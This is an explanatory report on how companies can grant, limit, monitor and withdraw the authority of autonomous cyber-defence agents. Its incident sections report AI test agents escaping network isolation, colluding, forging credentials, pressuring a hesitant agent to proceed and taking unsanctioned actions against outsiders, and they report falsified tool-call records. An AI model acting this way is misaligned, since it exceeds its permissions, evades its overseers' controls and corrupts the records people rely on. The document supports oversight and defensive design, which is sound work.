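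An exclusion can also stay in place after it is no longer needed. Microsoft's steps for excluding an address include entering a name and a note but not an end date, so somebody has to remember to remove the exclusion. An intruder who takes over a security administrator's account could add exclusions for the machines under attack, so the SOC should get an alert whenever the list changes.

Other software can undo a containment too. Microsoft gives the example of a script that regularly checks that all active employees have enabled accounts and could re-enable one that Defender had just disabled. A permissions specification should list every program that can reverse the agent's actions.

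### What Microsoft claims for automatic containment

Microsoft says the detectors behind attack disruption have a precision of at least 99 per cent, meaning that at most one positive verdict in a hundred is wrong. This is a much stronger claim than a 99 per cent detection rate, because a detector with that rate can produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. However, precision does not count the attacks that Defender misses, and an average across many customers may not hold for a company with unusual software.

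Microsoft also describes an attack on a workstation at QNET, a direct-selling company. Defender reached a decision 102 seconds after the first alert and isolated the machine 26 seconds later. Two of its detection engines had flagged the activity within the same second. A rule requiring two signs would not have delayed the response if the company counted the engines as separate sensors. Microsoft picked this case to announce the feature, so it shows what Defender can do but not how often it succeeds. At the time of the announcement, automatic isolation covered only workstations.

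Microsoft recommends full automation and reports that customers who used it had 40 per cent more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers on lower levels of automation. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and the figure doesn't reflect any legitimate work that automation interrupted.

Many companies may never have chosen their level of automation. Customers who joined after mid-August 2020 start on full automation unless they have set up device groups, and customers of Defender for Business can't change the level.

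### Darktrace's schedules and confirmation mode

Darktrace responds when a device departs from its normal behaviour. The company's product page describes responses ranging from blocking one type of connection to quarantining the device. Darktrace can also send instructions to other products, including firewalls and Defender.

One response, which has no equivalent in Calder's catalogue, restricts a device to what it or similar devices normally do. A laptop that starts scanning the network could still reach the email and order systems it uses every day, so a false alarm would cause its owner little disruption. This works less well during an annual stocktake, when unusual activity is legitimate. It also won't stop an attacker who uses only the laptop's normal connections.

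Darktrace can choose the response itself. A company that allows this has in effect authorised the most disruptive response available, so it should find out whether it can limit how disruptive the response can be.

Darktrace customers can limit autonomous response to certain times, devices or events. They can also use Human Confirmation mode, in which a person must approve each action. Darktrace says many organisations start in this mode and switch to full autonomy within weeks. AAA Washington, an American motoring organisation, says in Darktrace's *Keep the car running* that it started this way because it was "naturally risk-averse" and that the software took about two weeks to learn its network.

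Darktrace's *Stop the clock* describes a customer whose staff did not approve the proposed response, so the software did not intervene. Darktrace has a commercial reason to tell this story, but any company that requires approval runs the same risk.

### Which fields are missing

The table compares the two products with the fields in Calder's specification. Darktrace's product page is a sales document, so a field missing from it may still exist in the product.

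| Field | Microsoft's pages on attack disruption | Darktrace's product page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assets | Device groups, accounts and addresses | Chosen devices |
| Times | Not mentioned | Chosen times |
| Data sensitivity | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Action catalogue | Microsoft's list; exclusions apply to assets, not to single actions | A range of responses, or an automatic choice |
| Evidence required | Microsoft sets the threshold | Chosen events |
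| Action budget | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Approval | Not needed for containment | Needed for every action in Human Confirmation mode |
| Rollback | Staff can undo actions; isolation ends automatically | Not mentioned |
| Expiry of authority | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Halt | A support request to opt out entirely | Not mentioned |

A Defender customer can work around some of the gaps. Calder Parts could put servers with sensitive personal data in their own device group. It could also lower a group's automation level before a planned migration and raise it afterwards, but someone would have to remember to make both changes.

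The missing action budget is harder to replace. If a faulty detector flagged 300 of Calder's laptops in one morning, none of these settings would stop Defender after it had acted on the first five. Microsoft says its experts watch for abnormal behaviour around the clock, so the customer would rely on them to notice in time. Microsoft's directory tool, by contrast, has a built-in cap.

Evidence is the other field the customer can't control in Defender. The right threshold depends on what an attack looks like, which Microsoft probably knows better than Calder Parts, and on what an hour without the order-processing server would cost, which Microsoft doesn't know.

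### What official guidance asks for

Government guidance covers several of these gaps, though it concerns AI agents in general. The most detailed document is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies, including the UK's NCSC. The NCSC summarised it in a May 2026 blog post that New Business republished.

In August, the NCSC added interim advice after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. It plans to replace this advice with formal guidance. Turner reports the recommendations in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*.

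The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working out what to recommend. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project on agents' identities and permissions and asked for comments. NIST staff later discussed common mistakes in a blog post, *Back to the Future*.

| | Joint guidance | NCSC (May and August) | NIST |
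| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership | Define legal accountability and who owns the risk | Name who owns the agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it | Tie each agent to the user or system that operates it |
| Credentials | A separate cryptographic identity for each agent; fresh credentials for high-impact actions | A unique identity and the shortest workable lifetime | Short-lived, narrow credentials that people and agents don't share |
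| Pilots | Increase access and autonomy in phases, and reduce them after failures | Small, bounded pilots, starting in office hours | No advice yet |
| Shutdown | Let people interrupt tasks; restrict permissions automatically after unexpected behaviour | Be able to halt the agent at once, including its network access and its link to the model | Asks how organisations should revoke agents' keys |

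The NCSC wants the responsible people to have both the power and the incentive to intervene. An analyst at Calder will tend to leave the agent running if managers would blame the analyst for an attack that succeeded while the agent was off, but not for an outage the agent caused.

The joint guidance also recommends that organisations keep a register of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents actually running, and deny access to any not on it. This would catch a trial agent that somebody forgot to switch off.

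Some of the advice is harder to apply to defence agents. For moderately risky actions, the six agencies suggest having several agents agree. Two agents built on the same model may misread a server migration in the same way, so their agreement adds much less than agreement between two independent sensors. The NCSC also recommends running agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits which systems they can reach. A containment agent has to affect machines across the whole company, but its sandbox could let it reach only the log store and the enforcement point, which would pass approved commands on to those machines.

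NIST's project may eventually produce something closer to a specification for defence agents, because security agents are one of its three proposed uses. Booth and colleagues say these agents carry extra risk because security data is sensitive, but don't mention the disruption a mistaken action can cause. They ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. One answer for a defence agent is a short action catalogue with a route to human approval.

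Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses. In November 2026, the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments, and NIST had published a summary of the responses but no requirements. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's new term for AI.)

### Granting authority one kind of action at a time

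The guidance and the product settings together suggest a procedure that Calder Parts could follow before its agent disconnects anything. The company first lists every action the agent could take, including those its security products take automatically. It then ranks them, and the joint guidance recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

A rough way to measure impact is to multiply the number of people affected by the time they would lose. Calder's override window and rollback time add up to 40 minutes for a laptop and 30 for a server. If 50 people use an internal server, the ranking might look like this:

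| Mistaken action | Working time lost | Can staff fully undo it? | Starting authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolate a laptop | 40 minutes | Yes | Agent acts alone after a trial |
| Isolate an internal server | 25 hours | Yes, apart from lost work | Agent acts alone after a longer trial |
| Revoke an account | From minutes to days, depending on who or what uses it | Usually | Two people approve |
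| Terminate a process | Depends on the program | No, because unsaved data is lost | Analyst approves |

Mistakenly isolating one server wastes about as much working time as mistakenly isolating 37 laptops, so Calder's budget allows five laptops but only one server.

Next, the company names the people in the NCSC's list. The head of security operations already owns Calder's agent. Somebody else should approve its access, preferably the manager whose staff would be most affected by an outage, because a security team may judge the agent mainly by the attacks it stops.

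The agent then runs in shadow mode, without authority to act. Suppose that over two months it proposes isolating 40 laptops, and analysts agree in 38 cases. That is 95 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83 to 99 per cent. If the agent also proposes isolating three servers and is right each time, its error rate for servers could still be 60 per cent. Calder Parts could let the agent isolate laptops on this evidence but would need much more for servers.

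A few weeks in shadow mode mostly measure false alarms, because most companies won't suffer a serious attack in that time. The agent also never acts in shadow mode, so evidence of whether it can stop an attack has to come from range trials.

The joint guidance adds that agents built on language models may behave differently when being evaluated. Calder Parts could hide the trial from the agent by having the enforcement point discard each command and return a simulated reply. The agent would then base its next step on a false report that the laptop was offline, so only its first proposal in each incident would be reliable evidence.

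Unlike shadow mode, Human Confirmation mode lets the agent carry out approved actions, so staff can find commands that fail and learn how long approval takes. A company could use shadow mode first and then Human Confirmation mode for a period.

Once the agent has authority over laptops, the company has to decide when the agent may use it. The NCSC suggests running trials in office hours, when people can watch, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have worked. A company could instead use a schedule like Darktrace's to have people approve actions by day and let the software act alone at night. This provides help when the company most needs it, but leaves the agent unsupervised at night from the start. The NCSC's approach is safer for a new agent, and the company can switch to the other schedule later.

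### Reviewing and withdrawing authority

An agent's good record stops being reliable evidence when the agent changes. Calder's specification therefore ends the agent's authority to act alone when its model changes. A new tool or a new class of asset should also trigger a review.

This rule is difficult to apply to Defender. Microsoft updates and validates its models continuously, so customers have no single version to approve. It also added isolation to a function that customers were already using. Customers could review their settings every quarter and whenever Microsoft announces a new action.

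Poor performance should also lead to a review, but some mistakes are normal. Suppose the agent isolates 20 laptops a month and 5 per cent of the isolations are wrong. If the company suspended the agent's authority after two mistakes in a month, it would do so about once every four months even if the error rate stayed the same. With a limit of four mistakes, it would do so needlessly about once every five years. If the error rate rose to 20 per cent, there would still be a 59 per cent chance of reaching that limit in the first month. Server isolations are too rare for this kind of counting, so the company should require approval again after one mistake.

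### Who can suspend the agent

An analyst who sees the agent disconnecting healthy machines shouldn't have to find a manager before suspending it. Calder Parts could let anyone on duty in the SOC suspend the agent, but require its owner to turn it back on. An intruder could try to get the agent suspended by phoning the network team and pretending to be the analyst. The team should check the caller's identity with a code agreed in advance, and every suspension should alert the owner.

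The NCSC warns that stopping the agent's process may not be enough. Staff may also need to cut its network access and its connection to the model. For a defence agent, they should also look for commands that a security product has accepted but not yet carried out.

Defender has no obvious equivalent of Calder's phone call. A customer opts out of attack disruption by opening a support case and explaining why. An administrator could act sooner by setting every device group to "no automated response" and excluding user accounts separately. Microsoft advises against both measures for ordinary use, but a company should rehearse them in case it has to stop automatic containment quickly.

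### How analysts use AI assistants

Whether this procedure works depends on how people use the agent's advice, and there is little evidence on that. The best field study is by CSIRO (2025), Australia's national science agency, which analysed a ten-month trial in which 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire could put questions to ChatGPT-4. The analysts asked more than 3,000 questions, or only about seven each per month, mostly about routine tasks such as interpreting technical data, editing text and analysing malware code.

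Only 4 per cent of the analysts' requests to the chatbot asked for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious. CSIRO concluded that analysts preferred evidence and context to help them decide for themselves. Analysts may also have doubted that a general chatbot could give a reliable verdict. Either way, the finding supports designing approval requests around the evidence and showing the agent's conclusion less prominently. It doesn't show how analysts would treat an agent that can act, because the chatbot couldn't isolate anything and analysts chose when to consult it.

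The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded a research programme on autonomous cyber defence from March 2022 to March 2025. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) reports that researchers on the programme built prototypes with different autonomy modes and evaluated them with military users to explore how the modes might build trust. The article doesn't give the number of participants or the results, so readers can't tell which mode the users trusted or whether their trust was justified.

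*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) matches five levels of autonomy to analysts' roles, but illustrates the levels on a simulated range rather than in a working security operations centre.

Industry surveys mostly measure concern about threats. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) surveyed more than 1,500 security professionals, and 87 per cent said they were seeing more AI-driven threats. Darktrace sells products to counter those threats, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. The figure also doesn't show how much authority those professionals would give an agent.

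### Whether people really check approval requests

NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests approve them without thinking. It argues by analogy with a known attack on logins, in which an attacker who has stolen a password sends the victim repeated login prompts until the victim taps "approve". NIST offers no measurements of how this carries over to agents.

The analogy is imperfect, because analysts can look at evidence and it is their job to do so. But they are often overloaded. Mohsin and colleagues cite a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67 per cent of them. An analyst who treated approval requests the same way would leave many unanswered, as happened at Darktrace's customer. Fatigue could therefore lead to careless approvals or to no answer, and a company needs to watch for both.

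One remedy is to send people fewer requests. In the British government's trial of AI code scanning, one team passed each finding through six stages of agents, which challenged one another's conclusions before a person checked every line. One agent downgraded a finding after discovering a backup mechanism. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that careful scoping and filtering kept human review focused. Filtering is riskier for containment, because a filter that wrongly drops a request lets the attacker continue.

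NIST also mentions approved "flight plans", which let a person authorise a series of steps at once. An analyst at Calder Parts might approve isolating eight named laptops and blocking two addresses within the next hour, instead of answering ten separate requests. The plan should lapse if the attack spreads to other machines.

Calder Parts can't tell from approval logs alone whether its analysts are paying attention. If 95 per cent of an agent's requests are sound, an analyst who approves everything will be right 95 per cent of the time. The company could test analysts by occasionally adding decoys, such as a request to isolate one server with evidence that concerns another. The enforcement point would discard any decoy that an analyst approved, and the company would stop sending decoys during a real attack. If analysts refused 18 of 20 decoys, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere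 from 68 to 99 per cent, so the company would need to keep testing for some time.

The same test could show how much a second approver adds. If two people each miss 20 per cent of bad requests and judge independently, only 4 per cent will get past both. If the second person usually trusts the first, close to 20 per cent will still get through and requests will take longer. Calder's SOC supervisor and identity manager should therefore each answer before seeing the other's decision.

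## Incidents and unsettled choices in enforcement

Drills and decoys test for the failures a company expects, but incidents can expose untested boundaries that people relied on. Three well-documented cases involve controls on security software or AI agents. No deployed defence agent caused any of them, so they are better evidence about enforcement than about containment decisions.

### Three boundaries that people relied on

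On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, with no decision by an autonomous agent involved. CrowdStrike's product regularly receives small files that describe new kinds of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), these files are data rather than program code, and a validator checks each one before release. The company relied on that check to stop a bad file from crashing a machine.

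The check failed because the validator was built for 21 inputs, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value for the last input, so the mismatch did no harm. The new file required a specific value, so the software tried to read the missing input and crashed Windows. Ten days later, about 99 per cent of the product's Windows installations were online again. CrowdStrike's remedies included testing every field with specific values, releasing updates in stages and letting customers choose where and when to install them.

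In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to exploit software flaws broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but both restrictions failed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. METR had to use AI agents to read most of the records and warned that these agents made errors, so the details are less certain than the overall account.

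OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports a monitoring alert on 27 June. The security team opened an incident on 5 July and closed one weakness, after which the evaluations resumed. The people leading the response didn't know how much the agents were communicating.

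METR wants independent investigators to check whether a developer's countermeasures address the root causes of incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR did not examine OpenAI's remedies, which include two independent layers of network isolation and controls that stop a workload from changing its own network boundaries, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it improved its monitors using hindsight from this incident, so the claim is weak evidence that they would give early warning of a different one.

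OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around its public products can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. A hundredfold reduction would still have left seven of the 700 attackers. The effect might have been larger, since fewer agents would have had fewer partners, but instructions alone are not a firm limit.

The third case happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge on simulated networks. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and that boundary held because no agent tried to break out. There was no similar barrier between the agents and the internet. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and relied on the agents to keep to their task, but it had not specifically told them to leave outsiders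 alone.

In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Nine of those runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5. Nine in 43 isn't a reliable failure rate, because some agents found and used material that earlier ones had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm, partly because a human reviewer rejected the most serious attempt. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the first alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

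AISI now requires a justification for internet access and is adding live monitoring that can block an action. It also recommends limiting in advance what an agent could do if it exceeded its remit. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, drew a similar lesson in *Control. Ownership. Perspective*: "Don’t test without monitoring, and don’t monitor without control". He pointed out that AISI ran its test the week after OpenAI disclosed its own incident.

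In October, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents with rogue agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

### The search for cases involving defence agents

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler noted that neither AI incident happened in ordinary commercial use. But Hugging Face did have defence agents in service during the break-in there. OpenAI wrote that the company's "security team and agents" detected and stopped the activity. This is encouraging, although the account doesn't separate the agents' work from the staff's or describe what the agents had permission to do.

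Documented cases of a defence agent wrongly containing a healthy system are harder to find. A company that needlessly disconnects its own server has little reason to publicise it, so the lack of reports doesn't show that such cases are rare. Defence agents may also still be uncommon. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a structured discussion among military researchers, argues that technical limitations keep autonomous agents from scaling beyond controlled environments.

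There is better evidence that defensive work in general can cause outages. In November 2026, several American banks and the National Security Agency suffered disruptions. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked them to botched patches for software flaws. AI tools had found flaws faster than staff could test the fixes. One software executive said the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects.

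Human approval evidently didn't prevent those outages, so Calder's approval requests should list the services that depend on a machine as well as the evidence against it. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance defended the disruption as a necessary phase and compared it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs. The comparison suits a planned patch better than a containment made in seconds, because a road authority can put up diversion signs before it closes a bridge.

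### Where to put the enforcement point

An organisation can check an agent's commands in several places, and each has a different weakness.

| Location | Advantage | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The software around the agent's model | It can compare the whole request, including the evidence, with the specification | It covers only commands that pass through it |
| The operating system of each machine | It can see programs and files, and works without the network | A fault can crash the machine |
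| The network | It can block a route even if an intruder controls the agent | It usually can't tell one encrypted command from another |
| The identity system | Staff can revoke the agent's access from one place | It accepts any valid credential, including a stolen one |

Barbieri and colleagues chose the first location for PocketAgents. They treat the language model as untrusted and the software around it as trusted. This works as long as an intruder can't take over that software or reach the security tools by another route.

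Checks in the operating system can go deeper. CrowdStrike's software runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can watch programs start and block malware before it reaches the disk. But a fault in the kernel can crash Windows, as happened in the 2024 outage. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview that would let security products run outside the kernel. CIO Dive reports that the companies involved are finding the redesign difficult. Calder's permission rules don't need to run in the kernel. Only the component that isolates the machine has to be on it, and that component can be much simpler than a policy engine.

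The Hugging Face incident exposed weaknesses in the other two locations. OpenAI's network controls blocked direct internet access but let agents reach a shared internal service that had its own connection. The agents also found valid Hugging Face credentials that other people had accidentally made public. An identity check alone would accept those credentials.

Tallam proposes combining the locations. One component decides using all the facts, and controls in the network, identity system, machines and data stores each enforce the decision. An action goes ahead only if every relevant control confirms it. This reduces availability. If each of four controls works 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently, at least one will be down for about 35 hours a year, compared with nine hours for a single control. The agent could not contain anything during those hours. Tallam tested the policy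 engine but not the full arrangement.

The best starting point for Calder Parts is probably the intermediary described earlier, which holds the only key to the security product, backed by network rules that stop the agent from reaching the product directly. To test this, the company could give testers control of the agent's computer on a range. Calder's table has 79 combinations in which the agent may not act alone. The testers would try each one with all four kinds of control working and then with each kind switched off in turn, for a total of 395 trials. The company should also count how many legitimate isolations each arrangement blocks.

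### Keeping attackers from provoking containment

An attacker may want the agent to act, and may try to deceive it into doing so. The PocketAgents trials did not include this kind of deception. Barnes' simulator, which planted misleading instructions in the evidence, comes closest to testing it.

Calder's main protection is to require several signs from separate sensors, but an attacker can trigger them together on purpose, just as the unlisted migration did by accident. Requiring more signs also lets more real attacks through. If each sensor independently catches 80 per cent of attacks, a rule that needs a sign from both of two sensors catches 64 per cent, and a rule that needs a sign from all three of three sensors catches 51 per cent.

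It may be better to consider who could have produced each sign. Anyone on the internet can cause failed logins or send strange traffic to a server, so these signs shouldn't be enough to isolate it. Mass file encryption on a laptop usually requires control of that laptop. An attacker who stages it gives Calder Parts a good reason to disconnect the machine, and so loses access to it. This rule delays the agent's response, since it must wait for signs that tend to appear late in an attack.

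The company can also choose a milder response when the evidence would be easy to fake. Throttling a server's traffic does less harm than isolating it, but gives a real attacker more time. Or the company can require an analyst's approval before isolating any server, which protects the business from outages provoked by fake evidence but leaves servers exposed whenever the analyst is slow.

Action budgets limit what an attacker can achieve with one deception, but the attacker can repeat the deception. Isolating five laptops and one internal server loses Calder Parts just over 28 hours of working time per incident, so twenty provoked incidents in a month would lose it about 570 hours. The company therefore needs a monthly limit as well, and should require approval before the agent isolates any machine that it has already isolated by mistake.

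A trial on a cyber range could compare these rules by paying testers for the disruption they cause instead of the data they steal. Some testers would start with no access and others with control of one laptop. For each rule, the company would record how many hours of downtime the testers provoked and what share of genuine attacks the agent still contained. A rule that halved this downtime but caused the agent to miss most ransomware would not be worth adopting.

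### Widening authority in an emergency

Calder's emergency exception gives the agent more authority when an analyst doesn't answer. Under OpenAI's new rule for its own tests, by contrast, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. A company can't simply copy this rule for a defence agent, because pausing a test mostly delays research, while pausing a defence agent may let ransomware spread.

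There are three main ways to control emergency authority:

- Never widen it. This gives attackers nothing to exploit but may leave the agent too weak in a large outbreak.
- Let a named person declare an emergency. This adds judgement, at the cost of a delay if the person is asleep.
- Widen it automatically when preset conditions hold. This is fastest, but an attacker may be able to fake the conditions.

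Whether the automatic option is worthwhile depends largely on how quickly somebody ends the emergency. Calder's exception lets the agent isolate 45 more laptops and two more servers. If staff reverse a false alarm within the usual times, the extra isolations lose about 80 hours of work. Suppose that in a real outbreak they would prevent 300 laptops from needing an eight-hour rebuild each, saving 2,400 hours in all. The exception then saves more work than it loses if at least 3 per cent of emergencies are real. If a false emergency keeps the machines offline for four working hours, the loss rises to 580 hours and the threshold to 19 per cent.

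Calder's exception lapses after an hour, but nothing in the specification stops it from starting again. An attacker who faked one outbreak after another could in principle trigger 1,200 laptop isolations in a day, which is more than one for every laptop the company owns. The automatic exception should therefore apply once, and only a person should be able to renew it. Anyone on duty should be able to end it early, but ending it should not reconnect any machines.

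The specification must also settle who can declare an emergency. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent paused because it recognised that an action was unauthorised. Another agent then told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. An enforcement point should ignore claims of permission or urgency from other agents. It should recognise an emergency only if a named person declares one using their own credential, or if it has checked the conditions itself.

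No published trial compares defence agents with and without emergency authority. Calder Parts could run one on a cyber range, mixing real and staged outbreaks on nights when the analyst doesn't answer. The useful measures would be how many machines were encrypted, how many healthy machines were isolated and how long it took for somebody to end the emergency.

### When the agent loses contact

An agent needs different rules for losing contact with the people who supervise it, with the enforcement point that approves its commands, and with the model that does its reasoning.

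If the agent can't reach a person, it could stop taking new actions, continue with less authority or continue as normal. Stopping is safest against the agent's own mistakes, but an intruder could then stop it by cutting the phone line. Continuing as normal avoids this but leaves nobody to correct an error. In the NATO scenario, the agent had even more freedom and acted on its own after 12 seconds of silence. For an office, reducing the agent's permissions is a reasonable compromise. Calder's agent could still isolate laptops within its budget but leave servers alone.

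If the agent loses contact with the enforcement point, Tallam's approach would block every action. A company could keep a local copy of the rules at each site so that containment continues. However, two sites that can't communicate could each use the full action budget. Giving each site its own share would prevent this, but some of the budget would go unused when only one site is under attack.

A lease, which is a permission that expires unless a central controller renews it, can keep a disconnected agent from acting indefinitely. If an agent can isolate one laptop every 15 seconds, a ten-minute lease allows up to 40 isolations after the link fails, unless a budget stops it sooner. A one-minute lease allows only four, but the agent would then lose its permission during a two-minute network fault. The component that carries out isolations should time the lease, since an intruder may control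 the agent. Existing isolations should stay in force when the lease ends.

Hugging Face switched to a model on its own servers during the break-in, which shows that the model can be a weak point too. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends vetting such a backup in advance so that nobody has to improvise. Calder's agent loses its authority to act alone when its model changes, so a backup would need its own trial and approval beforehand, which would roughly double the testing work.

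There seem to be no published measurements of how defence agents behave when these links fail. A company could cut each link at random moments on a cyber range, both during attacks and on quiet days, and compare the rules by how much damage the attacker and the agent each do. Reconnection also needs testing, because an agent that reconnects with outdated records might repeat commands or isolate a machine that staff have just repaired. The agent should therefore update its records before it acts.

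### Several agents with conflicting permissions

Suppose Calder Parts adds a recovery agent, which restores servers from backup, and a patching agent. The containment agent isolates an infected file server, so the recovery agent can no longer reach it. The patching agent restarts the server, erasing evidence from its memory. The specification may permit each action separately, so checking requests one at a time would miss the harm the actions do together.

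The agents may not resolve this among themselves. In the Hugging Face incident, they developed signals such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP", and many followed them. But OpenAI also describes an agent that blocked another's work with its constant activity and ignored requests to pause. These agents were cooperating without permission, so a designed team might behave differently. Still, the incident gives little reason to rely on informal agreements between agents.

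One solution to conflicts between agents is to give each agent its own machines, which is simple until an attack spreads from one agent's machines to another's. Another is a priority order, such as putting containment before recovery. This works badly when the containment was a response to a false alarm and the recovery agent is trying to restore the server. A third is a lock that lets only one agent change a machine at a time. The lock needs to expire, or an agent that crashes while holding it will shut out the others.

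None of these stops two agents from disabling different halves of the same service. To prevent that, the earlier rule about paired servers has to cover every agent's requests, so that, for example, at least one payment server keeps running. Barbieri and colleagues suggest a coordinator to reconcile recommendations for a user, a session, part of a network and the whole organisation, but they haven't tested it.

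Testing gets harder quickly as agents and actions are added. Five agents with six actions each have 30 actions in total, which form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, without counting different machines or the order of events. Calder Parts could test every pair on a simulated copy of its network and use software to search for longer sequences that take down a protected service. If a lock and a rule for each service prevented all the failures found, the company would not need a more elaborate coordinator.

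### Protecting the specification from change

All these limits depend on nobody being able to change them unnoticed. Barbieri and colleagues assume that an attacker can't modify their manifests, and list digitally signed agent packages among their next steps. A signature lets the enforcement point detect a changed file, but only if the signing key is safe. In mid-July 2026, the agents in OpenAI's tests obtained a signing key for an internal service and used it to forge administrator credentials. Calder Parts should keep its key on a device that no agent can reach and require two people to sign any change that widens permissions. These precautions would slow legitimate urgent changes.

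An intruder might also reinstall last month's looser specification, which still has a valid signature because the head of security operations approved it. To prevent this, the enforcement point can refuse any version older than the latest one it has seen. Staff who want to undo a bad change must then sign a new version instead of restoring the old file. The asset inventory and change calendar need similar protection.

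Signatures don't catch mistakes by people who are allowed to make changes. CrowdStrike's faulty file came from CrowdStrike itself and passed its validator. A company could introduce a specification that grants more permissions on ten machines before applying it to all 968, and run the old version alongside it to compare their decisions. During that time, different machines would follow different rules. A change that only removes permissions could be applied to every machine at once if staff first check that it doesn't block essential containment.

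Records of changes need protecting too. METR estimated that about 7 per cent of the agent transcripts it evaluated contained falsified tool calls, though all the cases it found were small tests. It found no agent that had successfully edited its log afterwards, but couldn't rule this out. Calder's specification already keeps logs out of the agent's reach, but it should also require the enforcement point to write them.

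Testers can check most of this in a few days. They would try to edit the specification, replace it with an older version and delete it, first from the agent's account and then from a single administrator's. Each time, the enforcement point should alert the agent's owner and either keep the current rules or refuse every disruptive action. Testers should also withhold one input at a time, such as the data level or the number of servers already offline, and use specific values for the rest. CrowdStrike's tests did not detect a missing input because they accepted any value for it.
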